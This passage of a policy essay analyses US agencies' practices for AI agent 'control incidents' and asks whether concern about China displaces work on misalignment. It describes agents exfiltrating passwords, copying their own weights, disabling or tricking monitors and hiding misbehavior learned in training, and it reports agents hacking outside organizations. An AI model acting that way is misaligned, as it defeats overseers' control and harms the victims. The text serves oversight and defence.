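On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten "key practices" for organizations that train and test powerful AI agents. The title refers to "super intelligence" (SI), which agencies have had to call AI since an executive order of 29 September, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. The practices therefore apply to existing agents. CAISI had also become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

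The agencies' central term is "SI control incident." According to the National Law Review, this is an event in which one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. The limits can be explicit or implicit. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident but did not become one.

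"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. Suppose a company's agent emails a list of passwords to an outside address. If it was following instructions that a Chinese hacker had hidden in a message, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, and it would be a cyberattack. It would be a control incident if the agent sent the passwords because it had worked out that a copy outside the company would help it finish its task. Misbehavior also counts as instructed when an adversary trained the model to misbehave on a secret signal.

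This definition is almost the reverse of China-threat framing, since an action no longer counts as a control incident once a foreign government turns out to have ordered it. The agencies also distinguished control incidents, which an AI system causes, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. The two can overlap, as they did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But a control incident can also involve no hacking, such as when an agent makes an unauthorized payment, contacts someone outside the company, or moves a piece of machinery.

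The definition will be hard to apply in the first hours, when people can see only that an agent has sent the passwords. Investigators would have to search everything the agent had read for hidden instructions, and failing to find any wouldn't prove there were none. So they would again have to work out who was responsible, this time allowing for the possibility that nobody was.

The practices fall into five stages.

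| Stage | Practice | What the agencies ask operators to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need, use disposable machines, send network traffic through a monitored gateway, and be able to stop an agent fast |
| Prepare | 2. Organizational readiness | Assess risks, hold drills, bring in outside auditors, and start a run only when senior leaders accept the risk |
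| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Define what each agent may do, then watch the model, the software around it, the machine and the network |
| Detect | 4. Securing the monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs, and try to fool the monitors in tests |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep the weights, logs, recorded reasoning and blocked actions needed to investigate |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the agent, pause similar ones, cancel credentials it obtained, and remove hidden ways back in |
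| Recover | 7. Containment | Rebuild from trusted copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Tell anyone whose systems the agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Government | Make the reports the law requires, and voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses |
| Report | 10. The public | Publish details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

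Many of these measures would make sense against any intruder, but the agencies clearly had a capable and uncooperative AI agent in mind. They told operators to design controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes. They wanted "canaries", such as a fake password that triggers an alarm when used, placed where an agent has no reason to go. They paid particular attention to ways an agent might copy its own weights or run a model unmonitored.

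The advice on monitors goes further than most network security. When a company uses one AI model to check another's output for anything suspicious, the monitored agent could write something that tricks the monitor, so operators should treat the output as a possible attack. After an incident, people should verify the key facts themselves and cross-check them with models from a different family, presumably because a model from the same family might share the misbehaving model's faults. A further precaution, quoted in The Vanguard USA, is that operators may use AI systems to attack their own controls in tests, but only where straying outside the test couldn't harm critical systems.

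The agencies also recognized that fixing an agent can make it worse. Suppose an agent in training copies a file it shouldn't touch, a monitor catches it, and the developers penalize the agent every time the alarm goes off. The agent may learn to leave the file alone, or it may learn to copy the file without setting off the alarm. Hackers also learn from being caught, but the agent, unlike most hackers, is trained by the people trying to catch it. The agencies therefore asked for "training-safe recovery", meaning a repair that neither reinforces the bad behavior nor teaches the agent to hide it.

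The practices are voluntary, but the lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects courts, insurers and customers to treat them as a benchmark for reasonable care, which would give companies some reason to follow them. The document came five months after the May guidance, which also told designers and deployers how to reduce the risks of AI agents, though in less detail on training and testing. She nonetheless calls the later document the first government effort to do so.

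CISA has a smaller role in the reporting arrangements than its signature suggests. Companies are to send it whatever cybersecurity reports the law requires. Voluntary reports about control incidents and near-misses go to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, and are supposed to explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as any damage to computers. If an agent disabled its own monitor but never left the company's network, the company might tell only CAISSI and the NSA, or nobody, and CISA might never hear of it. CISA was also unlikely to get many compulsory reports in October, because the main rule requiring private companies to report cyberattacks was still under review.

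### Five weeks apart

CISA and the NSA signed the practices five weeks after they signed the distillation advisory. In the advisory, the agencies treated AI developers as victims and asked them to look for suspicious customers. The practices instead address harm that developers' own products may cause. Developers are supposed to monitor their agents, let outside auditors examine their controls, and inform anyone hacked by their agents. Neither the National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA reports that the practices mention China.

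This is strong evidence that concern about China has not completely displaced concern about misalignment at these agencies. If it had, they probably would not have put their names on detailed instructions for dealing with agents that deceive their monitors, especially a few weeks after accusing six Chinese companies.

CISA's signature on both documents is much weaker evidence against partial displacement than against complete displacement, because signing takes an agency little effort. The title pages would look the same whether CISA had assigned twenty people to the advisory and one to the practices or the reverse. NIST announced the practices and seems to have led the work. ExecutiveGov says that CAISI developed them with the other two agencies and drew on its experience of testing advanced models. Neither ExecutiveGov nor The Vanguard USA mentions new staff or money to carry out the practices.

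The incidents may also have forced the agencies to change the order of their work. In May, Raunak and Cihon listed two pieces of work to start with, one on attacks against AI and the other on misuse and malfunction generally. They didn't list separate guidance on agents that exceed their limits during training and testing, but that guidance came out first, after a summer in which agents repeatedly did so. The independence view explains this change better than anything about China does.

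But the incidents can't be the whole explanation, because the May guidance and the workshop came before OpenAI's disclosure. The agencies published the practices within three months of that disclosure, probably because they were already thinking about the problem and had material to adapt. People who knew how to find, contain and remove a human intruder had a good start on doing the same to an agent. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices draw on NIST's standard guide to handling cybersecurity incidents and refer to a report by CISA and NIST on protecting the digital tokens that prove a user's identity.

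So the documents fit a combination of independence and support better than displacement. But the support came from security expertise, not from fear of China. An agency that had spent ten years fighting only ransomware gangs would have known just as much about disposable machines and tamper-proof logs. We can't tell from the documents whether the agencies would have published sooner, or gone further, if they had been less occupied with China.

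The two kinds of work can also conflict. The practices ask companies to keep the weights of a misbehaving model, including copies saved partway through training, when an investigation needs them. Each extra copy gives a thief another target. A company concerned mainly with Chinese spies might prefer to delete the weights, and would lose the best evidence of what went wrong. It can store them safely on a few closely guarded machines if someone values the evidence enough to pay for that.

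### The organizations that agents hacked

TechRadar's columnist complains that the agencies wrote their practices mainly for the handful of companies whose agents caused the trouble and largely overlooked the organizations those agents harmed. Hugging Face wasn't training or testing an agent when OpenAI's models broke in, and he says the same of the other outside organizations affected, including an Australian government health portal. The agencies do tell developers to notify victims, but they give the victims little guidance.

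He makes a good case that notification alone isn't enough. He says that OpenAI told Australia about its agent's intrusion 84 days later, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies. Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days, so a victim that hears about an intrusion after four months may have lost the evidence and have to rely on the developer's version of what happened. He also points out that the agencies ask developers to cancel stolen credentials only if the developers control them, so a hospital would have to find any new account that an agent had created on its system.

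His company sells security services to such organizations, so he stands to gain from this argument. Some of his ten recommendations are ordinary good practice, and he acknowledges that the agencies deserve credit for a first joint attempt at a new kind of problem. But the gap he describes is real, and it is the kind CISA has traditionally handled. The agency could tell hospitals, utilities and local governments how to recognize an intrusion by an agent, how long to keep their logs, and whom to call.

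NIST has plans that may fill part of the gap. In November it published a report on the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. According to MeriTalk, NIST intends to revise its standard guide on incident response. One part would cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving agents and the AI supply chain, further work on keeping logs and sharing evidence, and a group for organizations to compare experiences. None of these plans has a deadline. NIST also sounds somewhat surer about the part on attacks than the part on malfunction, which is a small reason not to rule out displacement.

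According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, workshop participants warned that ordinary network monitoring may miss a change in a model's behavior. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several other services. An agent may also act differently when investigators recreate the situation, which makes it hard to reproduce what went wrong. These problems would be just as hard to handle if a foreign government had taken over the agent, so work on them helps with both misalignment and foreign attacks.

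### Experiments on divided concern

Documents show what agencies did while they were worried about China, but not what they would have done otherwise. Experiments can make that comparison, at least for the public. The closest large study contradicts the familiar accusation that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from the harms AI is already causing.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some people read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various dangers.

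As intended, the stories about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the two experiments that measured it. They didn't reliably lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, one measure of concern, the expected impact of present harms, fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment.

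The LessWrong forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the finding to support its general claim that people should assume such accusations of distraction are false. That is a reasonable starting point for public opinion, but Hoes and Gilardi tested whether concern about a remote danger displaces concern about familiar ones. Critics of China-threat framing claim the reverse, that concern about a foreign enemy, a familiar danger, displaces concern about a remote one. Displacement seems more likely in that direction. People can also rate both dangers as more serious without giving anything up, but an agency with a fixed budget can't spend more on both without cutting something else.

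Research on climate change offers a closer comparison in this respect. Psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new and urgent threat leaves less concern for a distant one. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) tested this by surveying the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown. On three of four measures, people considered climate change just as serious as before. The fourth, its seriousness for their own families, fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

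What people talked about changed much more. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent during its first months. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, describe research in several countries where attention to climate change also fell while worry often held steady or rose. They therefore think it helps to distinguish a finite pool of attention from a finite pool of worry.

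The experiment most relevant to China is by Genschel and colleagues, which Błaszczyk and Dyczek also describe. Europeans who read messages mentioning Russian military aggression, or COVID-19, were less supportive of climate policies than those who read only about climate. Mentioning a foreign enemy reduced support for dealing with a slower danger, much as critics of China-threat framing would predict. But an experiment in Germany did not find that the war in Ukraine reduced people's willingness to support climate action. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence that worry about climate falls during armed conflicts, though it calls the overall evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

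*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults that tested messages about an AI race with China. Some respondents read a nationalist message about the United States keeping its lead in AI, some read about the dangers of an arms race, and some read about the common interests of humanity. Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. The messages mostly made little difference, except that the warning about an arms race reduced support for military investment. Answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, so wanting a stronger military evidently didn't stop people from wanting cooperation.

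This is somewhat reassuring about the effect of a single nationalist message, but Zhang and Dafoe didn't ask about misalignment in this experiment, and their participants answered years before most people had used a chatbot. A better test would be to show half the participants an article about Chinese companies copying American models, then ask everyone whether developers should delay a model that had deceived its testers. If the article reduced support for the delay, that would be evidence of the most worrying form of displacement, a reluctance to slow down.

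### From voters to agencies

Even a perfect experiment on the public would provide only limited evidence about CISA. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the idea that individuals are easily distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Attention to China can take time away from misalignment without reducing concern about it. A CISA manager can be as worried about misaligned agents as ever and still spend the whole week on briefings about Chinese hackers because Congress asked for them. A survey would not show this, because her concern hasn't changed. But a government can divide the work between agencies, so CAISI's staff can study misbehaving models while the FBI looks for Chinese hackers.

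Concern about China and concern about misalignment could also rise together because they share a cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by encouraging hype and investment, pointing out that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the alarm. Similarly, better AI models give American officials more to fear from both Chinese companies and the models themselves. If both concerns grow together, this doesn't show that one helps the other, and it could hide some displacement, since officials might have become even more interested in misalignment if China had been less of a distraction.

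Staffing and funding would be better evidence than documents or surveys, and the public information about them is not encouraging. In May 2026, CAISI agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, reported that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that the center lacked the staff and computing power that the companies have for rigorous testing. These limits make the center easy to overload, and every evaluation of a Chinese model for Communist Party talking points takes staff time away from other work.

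Concern that AI models are becoming very good at hacking, which isn't specific to China, may draw more attention away from misalignment than concern about China does. The May agreements followed alarm about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The White House has since asked leading developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release so the government can assess their cybersecurity risks, according to Semafor's *View*. The White House doesn't plan to publish the details, and the columnist suggests that early access could also help the government with its own offensive operations.

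Testing whether a model can break into a power company is useful, because a model that can't is less dangerous if it misbehaves. But that doesn't show whether the model would break in without being told to, which is harder to test because the model may detect that it is being tested. A short-staffed center with 30 days to assess a model may well concentrate on what the model can do.
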